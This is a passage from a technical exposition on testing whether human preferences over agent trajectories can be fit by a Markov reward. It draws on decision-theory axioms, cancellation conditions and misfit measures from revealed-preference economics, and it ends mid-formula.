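The matching piles that a certificate produces have a counterpart in research on probability. In 1931 Bruno de Finetti considered people who can tell which of two events is more likely but have no numbers for them. He asked whether one axiom guarantees that some assignment of probabilities agrees with all their judgments. The axiom is that if event A is more likely than event B, then adding the same further outcomes to both leaves A more likely. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that this axiom is enough when there are at most four basic outcomes, but not when there are five or more. They showed that adding an infinite list of axioms, the *cancellation conditions*, is enough in those cases too (recounted in Conder and Slinko, 2004, *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*).

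Trajectory comparisons have the same structure, with visits in place of outcomes and rewards in place of probabilities. The mth cancellation condition holds if there is no set of m different comparisons, each used one or more times, in which the combined visits of the preferred trajectories exactly match those of the rejected trajectories.

Dana Scott restated the conditions in terms of vectors in *Measurement structures and linear inequalities* (1964), and most later work uses his version. In his version, a violation is an infeasibility certificate whose m non-zero weights are whole numbers. So if γ is rational, all the conditions hold if and only if no certificate exists. By Gordan's theorem, this is equivalent to some Markov reward fitting the comparisons.

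The simplest condition is *acyclicity*, which means the preferences contain no cycles. The second is *independence of a shared part*, de Finetti's axiom for trajectories. If two trajectories share some steps, replacing those steps with the same new ones in both must not reverse the preference. The preferences in the umbrella example break this condition, because replacing the shared action a in s0 with b reverses which action is better in s1.

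A labeler can satisfy both conditions and still have preferences that no Markov reward fits. Suppose a robot passes five rooms in a fixed order and either cleans or skips each one, so that a trajectory amounts to a set of cleaned rooms. The labeler prefers cleaning

- rooms 1 and 3 to rooms 2, 4 and 5,
- rooms 2 and 4 to rooms 1 and 5,
- rooms 2 and 5 to rooms 3 and 4,
- rooms 4 and 5 to room 2 alone.

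The robot is only an illustration, but the four comparisons come from Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg, who used them for events. Across the four preferred trajectories, the robot cleans rooms 1 and 3 once each and rooms 2, 4 and 5 twice each. The totals are the same across the four rejected trajectories, so no Markov reward fits. No discount helps, because each room always comes at the same step. Yet Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a complete ranking of all 32 sets that includes these four comparisons, contains no cycle and never violates independence.

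The list of conditions to check has to grow with the problem, so a fixed condition such as "no four or fewer comparisons conflict" is not enough. Peter Fishburn studied complete rankings of all subsets of n items, where the rankings satisfy de Finetti's axiom. He asked how large a conflict one must look for before concluding that a ranking comes from adding up item values. For every n ≥ 5, the answer lies between n − 1 and n + 1 comparisons. The upper limit matches the earlier bound on the size of a certificate, which is one more than the effective dimension.

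Fishburn conjectured that n − 1 is always enough. This holds for five and six items, but Conder and Slinko found a counterexample with seven. They start with items worth 27, 25, 24, 22, 19, 15 and 11. Some sets tie; for example, the first and fifth items total 46, as do the third and fourth. All the ties follow from seven basic ones. They break each of these seven in a direction chosen so that the seven resulting difference vectors add to zero, although no six of them conflict. Every other comparison agrees with the values.

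A labeler with this ranking behaves almost everywhere like someone who adds up rewards. A search for conflicts among six or fewer comparisons would find nothing. The linear program would find the conflict because it looks for certificates of every size at once. However, it can do so only if the data include a comparison for each of the seven broken ties. If any of these is missing, some Markov reward fits the rest.

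### The four axioms for gambles

Ordinary comparisons show which trajectory a labeler prefers but not by how much. Decision theorists infer the strength of a preference by asking about *lotteries*, which are gambles that produce one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Here the outcomes are trajectories. The notation pA + (1 − p)B means "A with probability p, otherwise B", and A and B may themselves be gambles.

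John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed the standard axioms in the 1940s. In the version that Bowling and colleagues use, there are four:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the labeler prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: if A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C is at least as good as a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities, and vice versa.
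- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then at some probability p the labeler is indifferent between B and pA + (1 − p)C.

Independence of gambles differs from independence of a shared part because the shared element C in a gamble happens instead of A or B, while the shared part of a trajectory happens in addition to A or B. The traveller who wants exactly one umbrella can therefore satisfy the first kind of independence while violating the second.

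A labeler satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a trajectory utility whose expected value ranks all gambles as the labeler does. Suppose the best trajectory has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. If the labeler is indifferent between a third trajectory and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the third has a utility of 0.7. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists for every trajectory. The resulting utility is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The four axioms don't require it to be a sum of rewards, so a Markov reward requires a further axiom.

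### Axioms that make the reward Markov

Bowling and colleagues add *temporal γ-indifference*. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the gamble A with step t placed in front of whatever A produces. The axiom requires that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

where ~ means that the labeler is indifferent. Replacing each gamble by its expected utility and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives a simpler equation:

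u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

So placing the same step before both gambles multiplies the difference between them by γ(t) and has no other effect on it.

When γ(t) = 1, all the probabilities are one half. Suppose t is a minute of charging, A is tidying the kitchen and B is standing idle. The first gamble is a coin toss between "charge, then tidy" and "stand idle". The second is a coin toss between "charge, then stand idle" and "tidy". The gambles contain the same three activities and differ only in which one the charging delays. A labeler with γ(t) = 1 is indifferent between them. A labeler who dislikes delays to tidying prefers the second, so their γ(t) must be below 1. If it is 0.5, they become indifferent when the outcomes that start with charging have probability 2/3 and the others have probability 1/3.

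Bowling and colleagues' *Markov Reward Theorem* states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have a utility of the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where h is any history that follows step t, and the empty history has a utility of zero. Most of the proof takes one line. Let B be the empty history in the simpler equation above. Then u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), and the utility of the single step, u(t), serves as its reward r(t).

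This class is broader than the one the linear program tests, because the discount may differ from step to step. The third reward in a trajectory counts γ(t₁)γ(t₂) times as much as the first, where t₁ and t₂ are the first two steps, so its weight depends on what the agent did earlier. Suppose a robot can either fetch a basket or wander about, and then cross either an orchard or an empty yard. The state is the robot's position. Fetching the basket is a small nuisance, but it doubles the number of apples the robot brings home from the orchard. The labeler therefore prefers fetching the basket if the orchard comes next and wandering if the yard does.

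These two preferences violate independence of a shared part, so no sum of Markov rewards fits them, even if the rewards vary over time. But the Markov Reward Theorem allows them. Suppose fetching the basket has a reward of −1 and a discount of 1, while wandering has a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.5. If crossing the orchard is worth 20 and crossing the yard is worth 0, then fetching the basket is better before the orchard (19 against 10), and wandering is better before the yard (0 against −1). So a rejection by the linear program doesn't show that the preferences violate the five axioms.

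The running example does refute them. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of the XOR pattern to the fifth axiom. In the simpler equation, γ(t) is never negative, so a shared first step can shrink a preference between continuations but can't reverse it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach similar results from three other axioms, each stronger than the one before it. Under the first, *memorylessness*, a shared beginning never affects which continuation is better. Added to the four axioms for gambles, it gives u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where the multiplier m(t) is positive and may exceed 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that this is nearly the same as their own axiom without the upper limit on γ(t). The two differ only when γ(t) = 0. Nothing after step t matters then, so t·A and t·B tie even if A is better than B, which memorylessness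 forbids.

The second axiom, *additivity*, produces the ordinary undiscounted return. Take two beginnings, τ₁ and τ₂, that end in the same state, and any continuations L and M from that state. For all other gambles N and K and every probability p, the labeler must weakly prefer

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N to p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

exactly when the same preference holds with τ₂ in place of τ₁. Memorylessness is the special case in which τ₂ is empty and N equals K. To see why additivity forces every multiplier to be 1, start with two identical coin tosses between a history h and the empty history. Place step t before h in the first toss and before the empty history in the second. Additivity keeps the labeler indifferent, so r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h). Unless u(h) is zero, m(t) must be 1.

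*Path-obliviousness* is stronger still. Two trajectories with the same start and the same end are equally good, whatever happens in between, and a trajectory's utility is a number for its last state minus a number for its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess and freestyle swimming as activities where this is reasonable, and gymnastics and figure skating as activities where it isn't.

The table lists the utility that follows from combining each axiom with the four axioms for gambles. The last column describes answers to ordinary comparisons that would violate the axiom.

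| Added axiom | Utility of step t followed by history h | Answers that violate it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any number for each whole trajectory | A cycle |
| Memorylessness | r(t) + m(t)u(h), with m(t) above 0 | X over Y after one beginning, Y over X after another |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r(t) + γ(t)u(h), with γ(t) from 0 to 1 | The same reversal |
| Temporal γ-indifference, with one γ for all steps | r(t) + γu(h) | Also: P over Q before one ending, Q over P before another, where P and Q are equally long |
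| Additivity | r(t) + u(h) | Also: a strict preference between two orders of the same steps |
| Path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | Also: a strict preference between two routes with the same start and end |

Both papers build on Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, which starts from a different object of preference. Pitis argues that a recorded trajectory is ambiguous. If a robot walks along the edge of a cliff and doesn't fall, should the labeler judge what happened or what could have happened? The paper therefore applies its axioms to *prospects*, each of which pairs a starting state with a policy, so that every risk is still open. There are seven axioms. Four of them play the same role as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and the other three are:

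- If two policies lead to identical behaviour from a state, the agent is indifferent between them there.
- The agent ranks plans for the future in the same way just before an action and just after it.
- What happens far enough in the future makes almost no difference.

These axioms imply a reward and a discount that both depend on the state and action. The discount can be above 1 at some steps as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

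Pitis's main example shows why a fixed discount isn't enough. An agent walks beside a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can drop down one level at a time but can't climb. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. Under the rewards and discounts in Pitis's supplement, dropping from the high path to the low one as fast as possible is worth 70, and waiting one step first is worth 60. From the middle path, the same choices are worth 80 and 70.

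With a fixed discount γ, a step along the high path must then have a reward of 60 − 70γ, and a step along the middle path a reward of 70 − 80γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ) per step, so over an endless walk, staying on the middle path is worth 10 more than staying on the high path for every γ below 1, when it should be worth 50 less. A discount of 0.5 for steps along the high path and 0.875 for steps along the middle path reproduces all the values.

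The practical harm may be smaller than the example suggests. Pitis proves that for preferences satisfying the seven axioms and any γ below 1, exactly one Markov reward gives the right value to the best policy and to every first action followed by that policy. An agent that finds the best policy for this reward also acts optimally under the original preferences. But the reward may misrank suboptimal policies, and labelers often compare trajectories from agents that are still learning.

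### What each kind of question can establish

Ordinary comparisons can refute a cancellation condition, and four error-free answers were enough in the five-room example. They can't establish that all the conditions hold for trajectories nobody has compared. They also can't refute completeness if the interface forces the labeler to choose, because the labeler must then answer even without a preference.

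The axioms that make the reward Markov are mostly about indifference between gambles. They are hard to test, partly because the labeler has to answer hypothetical questions such as "Would you rather have the robot toss a coin between these two runs or between those two?" The prospects that Pitis uses are even harder to present, and Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to elicit preferences over them.

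The other difficulty is that no finite set of answers can show exact indifference. A labeler who calls two gambles equal may have missed a small difference. A tester can at best vary one of the probabilities and find the range in which the answer changes. Bowling and colleagues do this in an algorithm that constructs a reward from preferences. It sorts the possible steps from worst to best, then searches, for each step, for the probability at which the labeler is indifferent between that step and a gamble on the best and worst. The search stops when successive probabilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

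The algorithm finds the discount by also querying the labeler about each step performed twice. If a step is worth 10 once and 19 twice, then 10 + 10γ(t) = 19, so γ(t) is 0.9. An environment with 40 state-action pairs requires about 80 outcomes, and each takes about seven questions at a tolerance of 0.01, not counting the questions for sorting. Some of these outcomes may be impossible, because an environment may not let the agent take the same step twice in a row. The algorithm also assumes the axioms hold. It can produce a reward even for a labeler who violates them, so the axioms still need to be tested separately.

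Human attitudes to risk also make the test results harder to interpret. Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices between gambles violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how people express goals is distinct from how they behave in pursuing them. This distinction supports the axioms as an account of rational goals, but it doesn't help a tester, who has only people's actual choices. A labeler whose answers to gamble questions violate an axiom may have a history-dependent goal or may simply dislike gambling.

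The axioms for gambles come from theoretical papers with no human labelers, so the grid-world questions below are constructions and not reports of experiments.

### Swap quadruples

Additivity has a simpler equivalent that translates directly into questions. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two first parts that end in the same state, and let τ₃ and τ₄ be two second parts that start there. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that additivity can be replaced by memorylessness plus the condition

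½(τ₁·τ₃) + ½(τ₂·τ₄) ~ ½(τ₁·τ₄) + ½(τ₂·τ₃)

The condition is credited to Richard Meyer, who discussed it in 1976 for series of numbers over time. The four trajectories form a *swap quadruple*. Each gamble uses every part once, and the two differ only in which first part is paired with which second part.

If τ₁ and τ₂ also have the same number of steps, the two sides contain the same visits at the same times. Every time-varying reward must therefore give them the same total, and so must every fixed reward at any discount. The lengths must match because, with a discount, a longer first part would shrink the value of whatever follows it.

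For a concrete case, suppose that a robot crosses a grid world from west to east and must pass through a doorway in the middle. West of the doorway, it takes either a muddy path or a paved one, with four steps in each. East of the doorway, it crosses either a carpet or some tiles, again in four steps. The state is the robot's position. The tester asks two questions with a shared beginning:

1. After the paved path, is the carpet or the tiles better?
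2. After the muddy path, is the carpet or the tiles better?

A labeler who finds the tiles noisy might prefer the carpet after the paved path but the tiles after the muddy one. This reversal rules out every Markov reward over positions, including time-varying rewards and rewards with a separate discount for each step, because they all assume that the choice of floor doesn't depend on how the robot reached the doorway. Adding "wheels muddy" to the state would fix this.

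Two more questions each compare trajectories with the same ending. Is the paved or the muddy path better before the carpet, and which is better before the tiles? A reversal between these answers also rules out time-varying rewards, but it still allows multipliers, as in the example with the basket and the orchard. All four questions are therefore worth asking. Of the 24 ways to rank four trajectories without ties, a Markov reward can produce only eight, because the best and worst trajectories must have no part in common. In the other 16 rankings, at least one pair of answers reverses.

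Larger designs can expose conflicts that no quadruple contains. Suppose there are three western routes, P, Q and R, and three eastern routes, X, Y and Z, and that a labeler ranks the nine trajectories from worst to best as follows:

PX, QX, PY, PZ, RX, QY, RY, QZ, RZ

The labeler prefers R to Q and Q to P whatever the eastern route, and Z to Y and Y to X whatever the western route, so there is no reversal among comparisons of trajectories that share a route. But the labeler also prefers PY to QX, QZ to RY, and RX to PZ. The preferred trajectories in these three comparisons use each of the six routes once, and so do the rejected ones, so no Markov reward fits. The ranking violates a condition that measurement theorists call *double cancellation*.

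A quadruple can also pass every ordinary comparison but fail when the labeler compares gambles over its trajectories. Suppose a robot can deliver one parcel before the doorway and another after it. The labeler prefers two deliveries to one and one to none, and thinks the first parcel is slightly more important. A Markov reward can fit this ranking. The tester then offers a choice between two coin tosses, one that leads to both deliveries or neither, and another that leads to only the first delivery or only the second. Many people would choose the second toss because it guarantees that one parcel arrives. Under the axioms for gambles, that choice rules out an undiscounted sum of rewards, as well as any time-varying sum.

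Training an agent on the reward that fits the comparisons could then produce the wrong policy in an environment with chance events, where choosing a policy means choosing a gamble. The agent would be indifferent between the two coin tosses, but the labeler prefers one. Whether this counts as a failure of the Markov assumption is partly a matter of definition, since the reward still ranks individual trajectories correctly.

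Varying the probability turns the gamble into a measurement. Instead of a fair coin, let the first gamble deliver both parcels with probability p and neither otherwise, and find the p at which the labeler is indifferent. Let D be the difference in utility between two deliveries and none. Let I be the *interaction*: the utility of both deliveries plus that of none, minus the utilities of the two single deliveries. Setting the expected utilities equal gives

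p = 1/2 − I/(2D)

If the labeler is indifferent at p = 0.7, then I = −0.4D, so two deliveries together are worth much less than the sum of their separate values. If the labeler's answer changes somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55, the interaction is at most 0.1D in either direction, and a tester can't make a stronger claim for additivity from this quadruple.

Swap quadruples are easy to find in existing data. Whenever two recorded trajectories pass through the same state at the same step, the tester can cut both there and exchange the second parts. If a simulator can replay the two new trajectories, the tester can ask all four questions.

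### Reordered pairs

Two trajectories that contain the same steps in a different order have the same undiscounted visit vector, so one strict preference between them is enough to prove that no fixed reward function fits the comparisons without discounting.

The tester can construct such a pair with a robot that patrols a house from a central cell. The northern loop passes the front door, the southern loop passes the back door, and each returns to the central cell in six steps. Both trajectories include both loops, but one starts with the northern loop and the other with the southern. They contain the same twelve state-action pairs, with the same next states, because each loop stays intact. Any trajectory that visits a cell three times contains two loops that the tester can exchange.

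The hypothesis under test is that order doesn't matter, which is narrower than the Markov assumption. A labeler who wants the robot to check the front door first may just prefer important things sooner. Write N and S for the values of the two loops on their own. With a fixed reward and a discount γ, the difference between going north first and going south first is

(N + γ⁶S) − (S + γ⁶N) = (1 − γ⁶)(N − S)

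For γ below 1, this is positive exactly when N is greater than S, so the tester should then show each loop on its own. If the labeler prefers the northern loop, a discount accounts for both answers. If the labeler prefers the southern loop on its own but still wants the northern loop first, as people who like to save the best for last do, no fixed reward fits at any discount from 0 to 1.

Even then a time-varying reward fits, because it can make the southern loop more valuable later in the run. Reordering moves steps to different times, so by itself it can't show whether preferences depend on when steps happen or on what came before them. A swap quadruple whose first parts have equal length can show this, because every part stays at the same time.

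When the labeler calls the two orders equal, the tester can bound any remaining difference without using gambles. The tester extends the north-first trajectory by one step, onto a cell with a coin, and asks the labeler to compare it with the plain south-first trajectory. The tester then repeats the question with the coin added to the south-first trajectory instead. If the labeler prefers the trajectory with the coin both times, the order of the loops matters less to the labeler than the coin does. Repeating both questions with smaller coins tightens the bound, but never to zero.

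## Measuring misfit when some labels are wrong

The exact check assumes that every label is correct. If a labeler errs independently on 10% of comparisons, the probability that 100 labels are all correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. A wrong label doesn't always cause a misfit, because another reward may fit all the labels, but this becomes rare once the comparisons far outnumber the free rewards. A large dataset will therefore almost always fail the check, even if the labeler's preferences come from a Markov reward.

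Economists have the same difficulty when they test whether consumers maximize a utility function. Dean (2015), in *Testing for Rationality*, warns that a single mistake makes a whole dataset fail the test, so nearly all real datasets fail it. Economists therefore usually measure how badly the data fail instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

### The fewest labels to reverse

The simplest measure is the smallest number of labels to reverse so that some Markov reward fits them all, which equals the number of comparisons that the best Markov reward fails to fit. In the running example it is 2 out of 4, because each of the two conflicting pairs needs one reversal. In the five-room example it is 1 out of 4, because reversing any one label resolves the conflict.

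The minimum never exceeds half the labels, because if a reward that produces no ties among the compared trajectories gets more than half the comparisons wrong, its negative gets fewer than half wrong. The running example is therefore as bad as a dataset can be on this measure.

When two trajectories have identical visit vectors, reversing the label doesn't make the comparison fit a Markov reward. A labeler with a Markov reward is indifferent between the two, so if the interface forces a choice, the label will be arbitrary. The tester should leave these comparisons out of the count and save them for tests that use several labels per pair.

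The minimum also helps interpret scores for individual rewards. Muslimani and colleagues propose a *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a given reward's ranking agrees with a person's. Without ties, it equals 1 − 2k/n, where k is the number of disagreements among n comparisons. A designer whose reward scores 0.5 can't tell from the score alone whether a better reward exists. But if the minimum is 20 reversals out of 100, no Markov reward without ties can score above 0.6.

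In economics, the counterpart is the *Houtman-Maks index*, the size of the largest set of observations that is consistent. Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, draw a graph with a node for each purchase and an arrow from each purchase to every other one that the consumer could have afforded at the time. They then look for the fewest nodes to delete so that no cycle remains. For trajectory comparisons it makes no difference whether we delete labels or reverse them. If a reward fits everything except the smallest possible set of deleted comparisons, it must get all of those wrong, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. (If it ties one of them, a tiny change to the reward would fit it.)

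Houtman and Maks look for all the smallest sets, not just one, which helps find bad labels. A comparison that belongs to every smallest set is a good one to ask about again. The running example has four smallest sets, and no comparison belongs to all of them, so we can tell from the count that at least two labels conflict with a Markov reward, but not which two.

### Computing the minimum

An *integer program* is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. To find the minimum, add an unknown zᵢ for each comparison, equal to 1 if the reward may get that comparison wrong and 0 if it may not:

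minimize z₁ + … + zₙ

subject to r · dᵢ ≥ δ − Lzᵢ for every comparison i,

with each zᵢ equal to 0 or 1 and each reward between −1 and 1.

Here δ is a small positive number and L is a large one. The reward must fit the comparison by at least δ when zᵢ = 0, and the constraint has no effect when zᵢ = 1. For undiscounted trajectories of ten steps, r · dᵢ is never below −20, so L = 20 + δ is large enough.

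If δ is too large, the program counts a comparison as an error even when the reward gets it right by a narrow margin, so the minimum comes out too high. If δ is too small, rounding can hide real errors, so the minimum comes out too low. For example, a solver that treats zᵢ = 0.00001 as zero allows the constraint to be violated by about 0.0002, which is enough to hide an error when δ is 0.0001.

Finding the fewest labels to reverse is NP-hard. If every trajectory contains a step that appears in no other, as with video frames that never repeat, then only cycles in the comparisons cause a misfit. The problem is then equivalent to finding the fewest arrows to delete from a graph so that no cycle remains, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

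Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues prove in *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* that, for consumer data, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within any constant factor of the Houtman-Maks index unless P = NP. This result doesn't carry over to trajectory comparisons, because either a reward or its negative always fits at least half the labels. But that guarantee is far too weak to be useful in a test.

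These results describe the worst case, and real datasets are often much easier. Dean and Martin (2009), in *How Consistent are your Choice Data?*, used data from an experiment in which 93 people each made choices from 50 budgets. The original researchers could not compute the index for six of these people. Checking subsets one by one is impractical. If the largest consistent set has 41 of the 50 choices, a search must first rule out more than 655 million larger sets. Dean and Martin instead listed the cycles and looked for the smallest set of choices that includes at least one from each cycle. This is the *minimum set covering problem*, which is also NP-hard, but good software exists for solving it. Their method solved the hardest of the six cases in under a quarter of a second. For one person, the original researchers had established only that the largest consistent set had at least 31 choices,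 and Dean and Martin found that it had exactly 43.

Heufer and Hjertstrand (2015), in *Consistent subsets*, use integer programs directly because the original algorithm of Houtman and Maks is too slow for larger datasets. Demuynck and Rehbeck report that their integer programs took less than three seconds for every measure they computed on experimental datasets.

Set covering also works for trajectory comparisons, with infeasibility certificates in place of cycles. There may be too many certificates to list in advance, but the tester can generate them as needed:

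1. Solve the margin program. If the margin is positive, the minimum is zero.
2. Otherwise, record which comparisons have positive weight in the certificate. At least one of them must go.
3. Find the smallest set that contains a comparison from every recorded certificate.
4. Delete that set and solve the margin program for the remaining comparisons. If the margin is still zero, return to step 2. If not, the size of the set is the minimum.

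This method needs neither δ nor L. At every stage, the size of the covering set is a lower limit on the answer, so the tester can stop as soon as that limit is high enough to settle the question.

### A test that allows for errors

Dean calls the measures that economists use somewhat arbitrary and says they generally lack a proper statistical grounding. Dean and Martin suggest that faster computation could turn one of them, the Houtman-Maks measure, into a formal test. A simple version of such a test for trajectory comparisons follows from the definition of the minimum, but no study of trajectory data seems to have used it.

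Suppose the labeler's preferences come from a Markov reward. That reward disagrees with the mislabeled comparisons and agrees with all the others. The best-fitting Markov reward disagrees with no more labels than that, so the minimum number of labels that must be reversed to get a fit is at most the number of errors. If the minimum is higher than any plausible number of errors, the tester can reject the Markov assumption.

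With 200 comparisons and independent errors at a rate of 10%, the expected number of errors is 20. The probability of 28 or more errors is 4.3%, and the probability of 27 or more is 6.7%. A tester who accepts at most a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting should therefore reject when the minimum is 28 or more. The same threshold works if error rates vary across comparisons but still average 10%, because by a theorem of Wassily Hoeffding, the chance of 28 or more errors is then no higher than when the rates are all equal.

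The test assumes no choice rule, so it is valid whether or not Bradley-Terry describes the labeler. But it requires independent errors. If a labeler misreads the instructions and reverses a whole batch of comparisons, the number of errors can easily exceed 28.

If the discount factor is unknown, the tester can compute the minimum for time-varying rewards. If that minimum is 28 or more, the tester can also reject fixed rewards at every discount factor.

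The tester often doesn't need the exact minimum. If any reward gets 27 or fewer comparisons wrong, the minimum is below 28. The tester can search for such a reward with any method, including the usual training of a reward network, as long as the network's inputs are only the current state and action. Only a rejection requires the integer program or the covering method, and even then the tester only has to show that the minimum is at least 28.

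The test is conservative because the fitted reward can adjust to some of the errors. With 20 wrong labels, the best-fitting reward may disagree with only 12 labels, but the threshold has to allow for all 20 and for the chance of more. This conservatism matters little when history dependence affects most of the data. If each of the four umbrella comparisons gets 50 labels and 10% of them are wrong, every Markov reward disagrees with about 100 of the 200 labels, far above the threshold.

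The test is more likely to miss history dependence when it is confined to a few comparisons. Suppose that only 30 of the 200 labels concern the umbrellas, that they divide evenly between the conflicting answers, and that the other 170 fit a Markov reward. If the labeler makes no errors, the minimum is 15 and the test doesn't reject. A minimum below 28 is therefore weak evidence for a Markov reward, especially if random labels would often produce one too.

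### Estimating the error rate

The threshold depends heavily on the assumed error rate. With 200 comparisons, it is 16 at a rate of 5%, 28 at 10% and 50 at 20%. If a tester assumes 10% but the true rate is 20%, about 40 labels will be wrong on average, well above the threshold of 28, and the tester could easily reject a correct Markov reward.

Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% rate of random answers rather than measuring it, so a tester can't use it as the error rate for another dataset. The tester also can't estimate the error rate from the comparisons that a fitted Markov reward gets wrong, because that would count every misfit as a labelling error and make it almost impossible to reject the hypothesis that a Markov reward fits.

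A better approach is to ask some of the questions twice, far enough apart that the labeler doesn't remember the first answer. If each answer is wrong with probability p, the two answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 10%, that is 18%. Working backwards from a disagreement rate q gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2q)) / 2.

This formula assumes that all comparisons are equally hard, but labelers make more errors on near-ties. Under Bradley-Terry, they err 10% of the time when the returns differ by 2.2 and 47.5% of the time when they differ by 0.1. A dataset with many close pairs therefore has many errors, even if the labeler is careful. Checking labelers on a few obvious comparisons catches inattention but misses these errors.

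Near-ties also make the formula's estimate too low. Suppose the labeler guesses at random on a fifth of the comparisons and is always correct on the rest. The average error rate is then 10%. Repeated answers disagree on half of the guesses and never on the rest, so the disagreement rate is also 10%. The formula converts this into an error rate of only 5.3%, which would make the threshold far too low.

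The safe choice is to use the disagreement rate itself as the error rate. If each comparison's error rate p is at most one half, its disagreement rate 2p(1 − p) is at least p, so the average error rate can't exceed the average disagreement rate. The repeated questions should be a random sample of the dataset's comparisons, so that they include the usual share of near-ties.

The estimate is also uncertain. If 10 out of 100 repeated questions get different answers, disagreement rates up to about 16% remain plausible, and at 16% the threshold for 200 comparisons rises to 42. More repetitions narrow this range but can't reveal errors that the labeler makes consistently, such as always missing a collision at the edge of the screen.

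Removing near-ties from the data lowers the error rate, but the tester has to do it without looking at the misfit. The tester can fairly let labelers answer "about equal" and leave those pairs out if they decide on this in advance, but they can't fairly drop pairs because a Markov reward gets them wrong.

### The smallest total slack

Counting treats all errors alike. Dean objects that counting measures ignore how severe a violation is, so a small wobble between two nearly equal options counts as much as a large reversal. An alternative is to give each comparison some *slack*, an amount by which the reward may miss it, and make the total slack as small as possible:

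minimize s₁ + … + sₙ

subject to r · dᵢ ≥ 1 − sᵢ and sᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison i.

This is a linear program, so it can be solved quickly even for large datasets. The rewards need no bounds because the 1 in the constraint sets their scale. The minimum total slack is zero exactly when some Markov reward fits every label. In the running example it is 4, because the two slacks in each conflicting pair must add up to at least 2.

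Any comparison that the reward gets wrong has a slack of more than 1, so the minimum number of reversals is never higher than the total slack. With 200 comparisons and a 10% error rate, the earlier test can't reject if the total slack is below 28, so there is no need to solve an integer program. A higher total doesn't mean the test would reject, because the slack may come from a few comparisons that the reward gets badly wrong or from many that it gets right by less than 1.

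Minimizing the total slack can also fit one wrong label while violating many correct ones. Suppose a robot either picks up a coin or waits at each step, and let x be the reward for a coin minus the reward for waiting. In nine comparisons, the labeler correctly prefers the clip with one more coin. In a tenth, the labeler misclicks on the clip with ten fewer coins. Reversing that one label would make all ten comparisons fit. At x = 1, the misclick needs a slack of 11 and the correct labels need none. At x = −0.1, the misclick needs none and the nine correct labels need 1.1 each, for a total of 9.9. The program therefore chooses x = −0.1, even though it violates all nine correct labels.

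Rescaling each difference vector so that its largest entry is 1 fixes this example. The misclick then counts no more than any other comparison, and the program's solution is x = 1, with a total slack of 2. But there are other reasonable ways to rescale, and each gives a different total. The total slack therefore can't be interpreted on its own, and it has no simple threshold like the one for reversals. Even under the labeler's true reward, the slack depends on the size of the reward differences in the mislabeled comparisons, which the tester doesn't know.

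The best-known economic measure of severity, *Afriat's efficiency index*, avoids this problem because it is based on money. It is the largest fraction e such that the data become consistent when we count one bundle as preferred to another only if the rejected bundle cost less than e times the amount spent. For example, Dean describes two consumers, A and B, who each have 10 to spend and face the same two sets of prices. Under the first prices, each could have bought their second bundle for 8. Under the second prices, A could have bought their first bundle for 7, and B could have bought theirs for 9. Both consumers contradict themselves once, so they have the same Houtman-Maks index. Afriat's index is 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, because A wasted more money.

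A direct copy of Afriat's index would give every comparison the same slack s. This is useless for trajectory comparisons, which lack the unit that budgets provide for measuring small violations. If s is less than 1, then r · dᵢ is positive for every comparison, so the reward fits all the labels and the tester can scale it up until no slack is needed. If no reward fits, the best option is the all-zero reward with s = 1. The index would therefore always be 0 or 1, which only repeats the exact check.

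Separate slacks are closer to *Varian's index*, which allows a different efficiency for each purchase. Cherchye and colleagues show that Varian's index is NP-hard to compute, while Afriat's takes polynomial time. Computing Varian's index means choosing which preferences to drop, because lowering a purchase's efficiency has no effect until it removes a preference. The total slack for trajectories avoids this difficulty because each slack enters its constraint linearly.

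Afriat's index is also sensitive to single errors. Dean points out that one crazy choice can send it to zero, after which further violations of equal or lower severity don't change it. Dean also describes a compromise that weights each preference by its strength and removes the preferences with the smallest total weight needed to make the rest consistent. If labelers rate their confidence, a tester could apply this to trajectories by minimizing the total confidence of the reversed labels, but the binomial threshold would no longer apply.

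### The distance to the nearest return

Neither measure shows how much harm it would do to train an agent on a Markov reward anyway. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) address this question in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*. They start from a ranking of all trajectories and look for a trajectory utility that agrees with the ranking and is as close as possible to the return of some Markov reward.

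Let u be the list of utilities, with one entry per trajectory. Let B be a matrix with one row per trajectory and one column for every combination of step, state and action. An entry is 1 if the trajectory takes that action in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. Then Br is the list of returns, and the program is

minimize ‖u − Br‖² over u and r,

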